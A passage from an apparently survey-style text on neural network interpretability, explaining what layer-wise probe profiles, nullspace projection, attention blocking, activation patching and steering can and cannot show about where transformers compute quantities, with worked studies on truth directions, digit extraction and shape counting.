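In an extreme case, the whole profile is a plateau. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers, although the intervention had its main effect at layer 5. The profile could not have singled out that layer. A plateau can also hide a repeated computation, for instance if layer 10 recomputes what layer 3 has already computed and the output depends on the later copy.

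A quantity can also be a by-product that no later layer uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image transformer to count between one and ten black shapes. The model had a vector for each image patch and a summary vector from which it produced the count. In the final layers, linear probes could decode the total count with more than 90% accuracy from a single patch containing a shape, yet replacing that patch's activation did not change the answer. At the last layer, the architecture guarantees this result because no attention step remains to carry information from the patch to the summary vector. Likewise, in a language model's last layer, the vectors at earlier tokens can no longer affect the next word.

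By-products undermine the claim that the network's answer came from a particular computation, but not the argument from hard targets, which concerns only whether the network did that computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) separates four claims that are easily confused: that a variable is present, that its effect can be attributed to particular components, that changing those components changes the output, and that the network uses the variable causally. A probe supports only the claim that the variable is present.

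A calculation that a probe detects may not affect the current output, even though training is unlikely to build a substantial calculation that is never used. The calculation may serve a later token or a different kind of input, or may be left over from earlier training. In the decision-tree experiment, the model was then trained to explain every topic normally, whether or not the user met the condition. The "surprise" behaviour disappeared after about 200 examples, but probes still predicted the condition with about 90% accuracy, and with about 85% after 10,000 examples. A weighted sum of the facts might conceivably reach 93%, so these scores don't prove that the model was still evaluating the whole rule. But they are well above the original 74%, so some of what the first training added evidently remained after the behaviour disappeared.

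### What the linear output stage forces

At the last token, a transformer multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get one score for each possible next token. Apart from an initial rescaling of the activation, this output stage is a linear classifier. If a model picks the right answer from its vocabulary 95% of the time, some linear classifier on the final activation must also be right about 95% of the time. A profile for the model's own answer must therefore reach high accuracy by the final layer, whichever layers computed that answer.

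Saurez and colleagues tested what happens without this requirement. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with remainders, with a small neural network in place of the linear output stage. The model was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. The linear probe succeeded in some runs, exactly those in which the embeddings formed a circular pattern.

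This is good evidence that the output stage can make a quantity linear, so a late rise may reflect the form the model's answer has to take. Saurez and colleagues also prove that any feature read through a linear map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. But their definition of such a feature already includes that a linear map can recover it, so the theorem does not establish which quantities in the middle layers are linear. An MLP can read a nonlinear encoding, and the linear map that attention uses to move vectors between tokens can carry a point on a circle just as easily as a plain number.

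The output stage also does not require a number to lie along one direction, since a linear classifier can pick the right label when the numbers are arranged in a circle. If the clock network's output stage had one token per hour, the network could skip its fifth layer and still output every hour correctly. The R² profile for the plain number would then stay at 0.045 up to the last layer, even though every output is correct.

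### Where does a language model determine truth?

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trained linear classifiers on a model's activations for true and false statements. The classifiers predicted truth best from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, and one using layer 12 was right 94% of the time. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) conclude from this study, in *Understanding Large Language Models*, that the model's early to middle layers determine whether a statement is true, and that later layers may still produce a false answer.

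The target passes part of the test for hardness, because a weighted sum of word embeddings probably can't determine whether an unfamiliar city is in a given country. The layers must therefore contribute something, but what they have computed by a given layer may be something other than whether the statement is true.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of the similar Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this type. When tested on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the same probes had an AUC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

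A product explains this, as it did for the colours of Othello discs. Let m be +1 if the city is in the country named and −1 if it isn't, and let s be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

truth = m × s

In a dataset with no negated statements, s is always +1, so truth equals m. A probe that reads m will classify every statement in that dataset correctly, but it will misclassify every negated statement. The upper bound at layer 4 therefore applies to matching the city with the country. Computing truth also requires combining the match with the negation, which a linear probe cannot do.

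Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as mainly capturing whether the sentence is negated. That can't be quite right, because negation alone doesn't separate true from false among affirmative statements. "Close association" is a better description. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest that it might correlate with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, they found that the direction from false to true for negated statements was opposite to the one for ordinary statements. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned.

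Poulis and colleagues measured a similar change. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, and the general direction, which works for both affirmative and negated statements, accounted for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for more. So Keller and Eisenmann's conclusion holds up reasonably well for simple facts, as an upper bound. By about layer 12, a linear probe can distinguish true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated.

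Probes do not succeed early for every kind of statement. Probes for the truth of equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" succeeded only in much later layers, as did probes for statements about how many of five cities are in a country. With just two cities, probes succeeded early again, probably because the model can look up each city separately and doesn't need to count. The model determines truth at different depths for different statements because they take different amounts of computation.

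The claim that later layers can turn correct information into a false answer needs evidence beyond the profile. It requires comparing the probe's outputs with the model's answers to the same statements and finding cases where the probe is right and the model is wrong. Even in those cases, the model's answer might not depend on the information the probe detects.

### The claim that each shape supports

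Let V be any family of probes, such as linear ones. If the best probe in V can predict the target from layer L, the computation remaining after L is no more than V can do; otherwise, it is more than V can do. Linear probes therefore give a strong upper bound on the remaining computation when they succeed, but only a weak lower bound when they fail, because what remains may be the whole calculation or just a change of form. A small neural probe gives a weaker upper bound when it succeeds and, provided it had enough data, a stronger lower bound when it fails.

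For a hard target, the different shapes then support these claims:

| Shape | Upper bound on where the work is finished | Lower bound on where it is done |
|---|---|---|
| High from the input onwards | none, because the target was not hard | none |
| Jump at layer L | layer L | none, since earlier layers may hold it nonlinearly or at another token |
| Steady rise | first layer with a score that no baseline can reach | none |
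| Plateau | the layer where it starts | none |
| Peak, then decline | first layer close to the peak | none, and the decline shows only that later layers changed or buried the linear form |
| Low at every layer | none | none |

If a probe can compute the target by adding up its ingredients, the profile no longer gives an upper bound on the layer where the network computes the target, either. A jump in probe accuracy then shows the layer at which the ingredients became available at that token. It also shows that no earlier layer had represented the sum along a single direction there, which gives a lower bound only on when the sum appears in that form.

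Because the model's output stage is linear, a profile can also give a lower bound on where the computation ends. If no linear classifier can predict the model's output token from the last token's activation at layer L, later layers must still do something to produce it. They may calculate the answer, change its form, or copy it from another token. If the probe's accuracy is low even at the final layer, the probe is at fault, because the model's own output stage predicts the token from that activation.

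*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports a profile for Gemma 4 12B, which processes sound without a separate audio network, so its own layers have to do whatever is needed to recognise speech sounds. The score is macro-F1, the average across speech sounds of how reliably the probe identifies each one, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.04 at the embeddings, peaked at 0.649 at layer 11, and fell to 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48. The embeddings did little better than shuffled labels, which scored 0.016, so the first 11 layers must have done most of what makes the sounds decodable, though part of that may be attention collecting information about the sound from neighbouring tokens. The paper also reports the earliest layer that scores within one standard error of the peak, which is the better number to quote as an upper bound.

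## Testing by intervention whether the network uses what the probe reads

A profile can give an upper bound on where the network finishes a computation, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the result. To find out, researchers change the activations during a run and observe the output. They can delete the probed quantity, block a connection that might carry it, replace it with its value from another input, or increase or decrease it.

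### Removing the probed directions

Let v be the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length 1. Then h · v is the amount of the activation h along that direction, and

h′ = h − (h · v)v

deletes it. The rest of the network runs on h′. If h · v has an average far from zero, this also shifts all activations by a constant, which can bias the output even if the network ignores differences between examples. Setting h · v to its average instead of zero avoids that.

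Deleting a probe's direction once may not remove all the linear information about the target. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, h₁ = T + n and h₂ = n, where T is the target and n is unrelated noise of the same variance. The perfect probe is h₁ − h₂. Deleting its direction leaves T/2 + n in both coordinates, and a new probe can still predict T with an R² of 0.2. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a classifier, deletes its directions, and repeats this on what is left until no classifier beats guessing the most common label. For a single numerical target, it is enough to delete the direction whose entries are the covariances between the target and each coordinate. Every remaining covariance is then zero, so the best linear R² is also zero. In the example, this direction points along h₁, so deleting it leaves only n.

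In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove a linguistic property from the final vectors of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Accuracy before the removal was 94%, because the input included the word itself. As a control, they removed as many random directions from the 768-dimensional vectors as INLP had removed.

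| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

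Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that probes can decode but the network does not need. Probes predicted them far better than the 59% achieved by guessing, yet removing information about them did not hurt the network's performance. Earlier layers may still have used that information.

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property. This is weaker evidence than the individual cases, because the damage also depends on how many directions they removed. Deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of any vector, and deleting random directions instead was nearly as harmful. Subtracting the damage from random deletion raises the rank correlation to about 0.58, though six properties are too few to establish either correlation.

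Removing a property can also destroy other information. "Amnesic Probing" checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the word-prediction stage and fine-tuning it. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so losing the labels is enough to explain the damage. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

They then removed properties from one layer at a time and let the later layers run. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, coarse parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only near the final layer. When the word was visible, probe accuracy was above 80% at every layer, but removing parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered BERT's accuracy by 41 percentage points. The result for visible words conflicts with the order Tenney and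 colleagues had proposed, in which parts of speech belong to the early layers.

### Blocking an attention route

At each position, attention scores the tokens it can read from, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to combine information from those tokens. To block a route from one token to another, researchers set its score to a large negative number, such as −10⁹. Its weight becomes zero, and the other weights increase so that the total is still 1. This method requires no probe direction and tests whether a position depends on any information from another token at that layer, but it doesn't identify that information.

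Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied two-layer models that read strings of nested brackets, such as "([{}])", and had to predict which bracket closes next. On the harder versions of the task, probes predicted how deeply nested a position was with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the directions the probes used did not lower the models' accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random attention route.

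The model therefore depends on finding the matching opener, but it may still use depth to find it. Deleting a direction without hurting performance shows only that the model can perform the task without that direction. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that attention compares to compute its scores and found that the probed directions do affect which opener the model selects.

### Activation patching

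*PatchLens* (2026) explains activation patching with two prompts and three runs. The model continues the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris", and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The third run uses the target prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the source run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer in this context. Repeating the test at every layer gives a causal profile. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

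A common score is

recovery = (patched − target) / (source − target)

where each term might be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The result is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if the output fully matches the source run. It is negative if the patch moves the output the wrong way.

In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) use patching to test separately whether a group of components is sufficient and whether it is necessary. To test sufficiency, they patch only that group and check whether the output responds as it would to the source input. To test necessity, they patch everything else and check whether the response disappears. A component with a working backup can be sufficient without being necessary. They studied a network that predicts radar signals from body movements and found that half of the components accounted for 91% of the network's agreement with the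 Doppler law, which relates speed to frequency.

Patching a whole vector shows where information arrives, not where the network computes with it. In the four-layer adder, replacing the vector at the equals sign after layer 2 with the one from another prompt makes the network output that other prompt's sum, although it hasn't added anything yet. In the bracket models, recovery jumped from 0 to 100% at the second layer's attention. This locates the crucial step well because the task consists mainly of retrieving one token.

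### Moving activations along the probe direction

Researchers can also add a multiple of the probe direction,

h′ = h + αv

and check whether the output changes as expected. This is called steering. (Levy and Geva's digit flipping was a related test on circles.)

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish pairs of prompts that differed only in their framing, such as "Answer immediately" and "Take your time". In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, steering along the direction for effort shortened answers by 28%, while accuracy on maths questions rose from 81% to 88%. Probes in the two largest Qwen models could distinguish almost perfectly between prompts asking for an explanation for a researcher and those asking for one for a small child, but steering along the direction for audience expertise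 had almost no effect.

Li and colleagues go somewhat beyond the evidence when they call audience expertise "read-only". They steered with α = 1 and α = −1, and whether such a step is large depends on how much activations normally vary along the direction. The test questions were also maths problems, where the audience may matter less. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, found no effect of steering at any tested strength, but patching whole activations did have an effect that depended on the layer. So if steering along one direction has no effect, the network may still use the layer.

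Successful steering can also mislead. In the adder, moving the vector at the equals sign along the probe direction after layer 2 raises the copies of both a and b, so the network outputs a larger sum. Deleting the direction stops the network from outputting the correct sum. Layer 2 contains only the operands, but both tests suggest that it contains a sum the network uses.

### A transformer that extracts digits

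Darade and Thorat combined probing, blocking and patching on a task with a known formula. Their transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must output the digit at that position when N is written in base B. For example, 255 = 15 × 16 + 15, so in base 16 the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The formula is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B takes the remainder after division by B. Numbers ranged from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. Three ten-layer models, trained from different random weights, gave the right answer for 99.83% of held-out combinations on average.

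The formula suggests that the model computes Bᴰ, divides N by it, rounds down and takes the remainder. Linear probes could decode a quantity for every step. Layers count from zero, and the baseline is a linear regression on N, B and D:

| Quantity | Best position and layer | R² | Baseline R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ | token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
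| ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ | token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | first answer digit, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Probes on the randomly initialized networks, before any training, were a much stronger baseline than the regression. They decoded some intermediate quantities nearly as well as probes on the trained networks. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and 1 for Bᴰ at layer 0, and 89% for the answer at layer 9. For the quotients it never closed more than 33%, so much of their high score does not come from anything the model learned.

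The negative controls were probes at the last digits of N and B. These tokens come before D in the prompt, so their vectors cannot depend on D. Some of these probes scored below zero. They had no regularization penalty, so they probably fit chance patterns in the training data.

Two features of the data make the high scores less impressive. First, the quotient equals N when D is 0 and is usually much smaller otherwise, so in base 16 a rule that returns N for D = 0 and one constant for every other position would have an R² above 0.99 without doing any division. Second, the probing data for each model contained only ten bases. A random split puts the same combinations of B and D in the training and test sets, so the probe may partly have memorised Bᴰ.

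Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the two output positions to the token for D:

| Blocked layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0–1 | 73.1% |
| 0–2 | 55.9% |
| 0–9 | 32.1% |
| 1–9 | 35.1% |
| 2–9 | 91.0% |
| 4–9 | 99.8% |

Accuracy depends little on the later route as long as the early one is open. The sharpest change comes at layer 1, whose attention reads the vector at D's token after layer 0. But later layers can partly replace the early route, since accuracy is still 73.1% when only layers 0 and 1 are blocked. Blocking every layer cuts off the output positions from D, and the remaining 32.1% accuracy presumably comes from guesses such as 00, the correct answer for positions beyond the first digit of N.

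Blocking shows that the outputs need this token, but not what they get from it. In attention, a token's key determines how much weight it receives, and its value determines what it passes on. To test what the outputs get, they patched the keys and values that the output positions read from the token for D, replacing them with those from another prompt, the donor. They left the token's own vector unchanged. Patching only layer 1, with donors that differed in D, produced the donor's answer 67.6% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 42.7% to 81.1%.

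Patching the route at every layer gave a much clearer result. Each original prompt had three donors, each of which differed from it in only one input and had a different correct answer:

| Input that differs | Keeps the original answer | Gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

If the outputs relied on a quotient from this token, a donor with a different N should have changed the answer, but it did not. The outputs evidently use the token only for information about D. A probe can read the quotient there, but the quotient does not reach the outputs by this route in a form that affects the answer.

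Darade and Thorat point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position. The quotient may therefore be decodable there because operations that help the output positions produce related quantities elsewhere as a side effect. Probes also decode the quotient well from an untrained network, which suggests that its decodability is partly independent of training.

Finally, they searched for a small set of attention routes that would be enough to answer most of the questions correctly. The resulting circuits kept about 20% of the candidate connections and still answered 93.4% of the held-out questions correctly. In these circuits, N, B and D travel to the output positions along mostly separate routes and come together there.

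Darade and Thorat have strong evidence for their conclusion, but it concerns only one route. They do not claim that the model never carries out the formula. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so a quotient might still arise there. They also do not claim that their circuit is the only sufficient one or the smallest, or that the model can handle numbers outside the trained range.

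### Counting shapes in an image

In the digit model, a probe can decode a quantity that the network does not pass on. Huang and Chang also found the opposite in their image transformer that counts black shapes. They ran it on an image with two shapes, A and B, and on a copy without B. In the middle layers, patching A's activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the count from 1 to 2. Since A is in both images, its activation must contain information about the rest of the picture. Yet linear probes could not accurately read the total count from such activations until the final layers, where patching no longer had an effect.

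The low probe accuracy may partly be due to the small dataset, which had only 750 training images for activations with 768 coordinates. But patching also suggests that the count in the middle layers is imprecise. When the clean image had three shapes and the copy only one, patching the shared shape raised the count to 2, never to 3.

Probing and patching also gave different results for the summary vector, from which the model reads out its count. Probes could decode the count from this vector with over 90% accuracy from the middle layers on, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing information from the image patches into the summary vector. If so, later layers may overwrite a patched count. Patching the summary vector while blocking its later attention to the image would test this.

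### A flat probe curve and a narrow causal effect

Zhang and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish navigation questions from logic questions with perfect accuracy at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. This is little evidence of spatial reasoning, because the two kinds of questions use different words.

The intervention removed the direction given by the average text-token embedding minus the average image-token embedding, at one layer at a time. At layer 5, accuracy on navigation questions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logic questions rose by 5.6. Navigation accuracy fell by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7 and by at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4. In a separate run, removing the direction at layer 20 made no difference. A probe that received only the activation's component along this direction scored 1.000 at layer 5, but it also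 did well up to layer 15, so it could not have singled out layer 5 either.

Random directions did not reproduce the effect, even when Zhang and colleagues scaled them to remove the same amount of the activation, so the effect depends on the direction. It is less clear whether the effect concerns spatial reasoning. The navigation questions ask whether a series of moves ends where it began, so guessing yes or no should be right about half the time. Accuracy fell from 42.0% to 14.4% after the intervention. A model that had only lost track of space should do better than that, so the intervention may also have affected how the model gives its answer.

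They also report directions that are influential but hard to read from. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing one such direction had a large and specific effect at layer 8. Yet the activation's component along that direction distinguished the two kinds of question with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

### A truth direction that affects the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe direction that the model does use. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely when asked whether statements were true. At layer 20, the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues still separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Removing this direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

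They then asked which parts of the direction were responsible. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each activation as a sum of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 16,384 features. They removed 16 at a time:

| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features chosen for their contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% |
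| Features aligned with the probe that the model's answer is also sensitive to | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| Random features | 0.7% |

Removing the features that best match the probe's weights had a modest effect, partly because this match doesn't account for how active a feature is. Removing features chosen by their contribution to the probe's output worked nearly as well as removing the whole direction. The probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which features within a direction matter, but the probe can still help find them.

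In one test with 800 statements, the intervention changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". This imbalance partly reflects the model's original answers, 710 of which were "True". About 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" answers. Some of that difference in rates could come from a constant push towards "False", since the intervention removes a feature's average activity along with its variation between statements. Tiwari and colleagues rightly describe the effect as control over the output and not as restored honesty, because accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

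### How interventions can mislead

An intervention may create activations that the network never produces on its own. If the output then changes, the cause may be general disruption rather than the loss of the probed quantity. Tiwari and colleagues therefore checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. Random controls of the same size are just as important. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), patching in activations from undisturbed prompts repaired 42.3% of failures in the last third of Qwen2.5-14B, but random patches repaired 20.5%. Patches from real runs are usually safer than deletions, though they can still combine activations that would never occur together.

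Backup routes cause the opposite mistake. If either of two copies is enough, removing one has no effect, and a researcher may conclude that the network uses neither. The digit model partly compensated through a backup route when its early route was blocked. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports an average effect of about zero for single-layer patches at every depth of LLaMA-2 13B. The paper notes that the processing might be spread over many layers or happen at a site the method missed, and suggests patching several consecutive layers together. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found less recovery from single-layer patches in Gemma than in Llama models, although steering worked better in Gemma. It suggests that Gemma spreads the effect across layers.

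Removal is often incomplete. INLP deletes only what a linear probe can read, so in the network that multiplies two signs, it would have nothing to delete about the product after layer 2, and layer 3 would compute the product as usual. Later layers can also restore a deleted property. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers did only 6 to 13 percentage points worse than normal.

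An intervention can change the output even along a direction that the network does not normally use. Suppose h₁ contains the target T but does not affect later layers, while h₂ is always zero but would strongly affect later layers if it changed. In a run with T = 2, a researcher replaces the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 with the one from a donor run with T = 6. The activation changes from (2, 0) to (4, 2), and the new value of h₂ changes the output in proportion to the difference in T. This makes it look as if the network uses T, although the unmodified network never does. Swapping h₁ and h₂ separately would reveal the problem, because neither swap changes the output.

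Chameleon shows how hard it is to identify the direction a network uses. Zhang and colleagues found two nearly perpendicular directions at layer 5 that each affected accuracy on navigation questions when removed. The effect of deleting the original direction at layer 5 was specific to that direction. Restoring it at layer 6 recovered 8.0 percentage points of accuracy, but random directions recovered 6.8 on average, so the recovery was not specific.

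### Setting a probe profile beside a causal profile

The two profiles should concern the same quantity and use the same examples, layers and token positions. A probe on the last token is hardly comparable to a patch on the subject of the sentence. Causal effects also need their own baseline at every layer, such as the effect of random changes of the same size.

A probe curve and one patching curve are still not enough to locate a computation. The four-layer adder shows what is missing. "Yes" means that the answer changes as expected when the part in question comes from another prompt:

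| Test | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the probe for the sum at the equals sign | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace the vector at b | yes | no | no |
| Replace the whole vector at the equals sign | no | yes | yes |
| Replace only the copy of a at the equals sign | no | yes | no |
| Replace only the sum at the equals sign | no | no | yes |

The probe and the whole-vector patch agree perfectly, and both point to layer 2. Only the separate swaps show that layer 3 adds the numbers. The answer depends on the copies of a and b before that layer and on the sum after it. Feucht and colleagues used this kind of test to find where Llama-3.1-8B calculates with months. The test requires directions for the inputs as well as the result, and a researcher who has to search for these directions should test them on new examples.

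When the output is a number, R² can measure both probing and intervention results at each layer. Zhou and colleagues know every intermediate value in their artificial target functions, so they can calculate what the output should be if one of those values were different. They patch the part of the network that seems to hold the value and compute R² between the patched output and the calculated one. Plotting this R² beside the probe's held-out R² would show which layers contain a readable value that has no effect on the output, and which contain a value that affects the output but that a linear probe misses.

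Agreement between a probing curve and a patching curve is convincing only if both could have turned out otherwise. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared prompts written in styles associated with women and with men. Probes detected the style from layer 1 and did best at layer 5, and patching changed the output most in layers 0 to 7. The paper concludes that the probed representations matter to the model. But the patching effect fell only from about 6.5 in the early layers to 5.4 at layer 22, so it barely distinguishes one depth from another. Patching every token's vector would give a flat curve, because the rest of the run would match the donor's whichever layer was patched.

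Disagreement between a probe and an intervention can be just as ambiguous. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, patches in the early layers repaired the most failures, while the signal that a model was going to fail became clear only in late layers. The two results are compatible if an early disturbance grows as it passes through the network, because a patch would then work best before the disturbance spreads, while a probe would detect it most easily afterwards.
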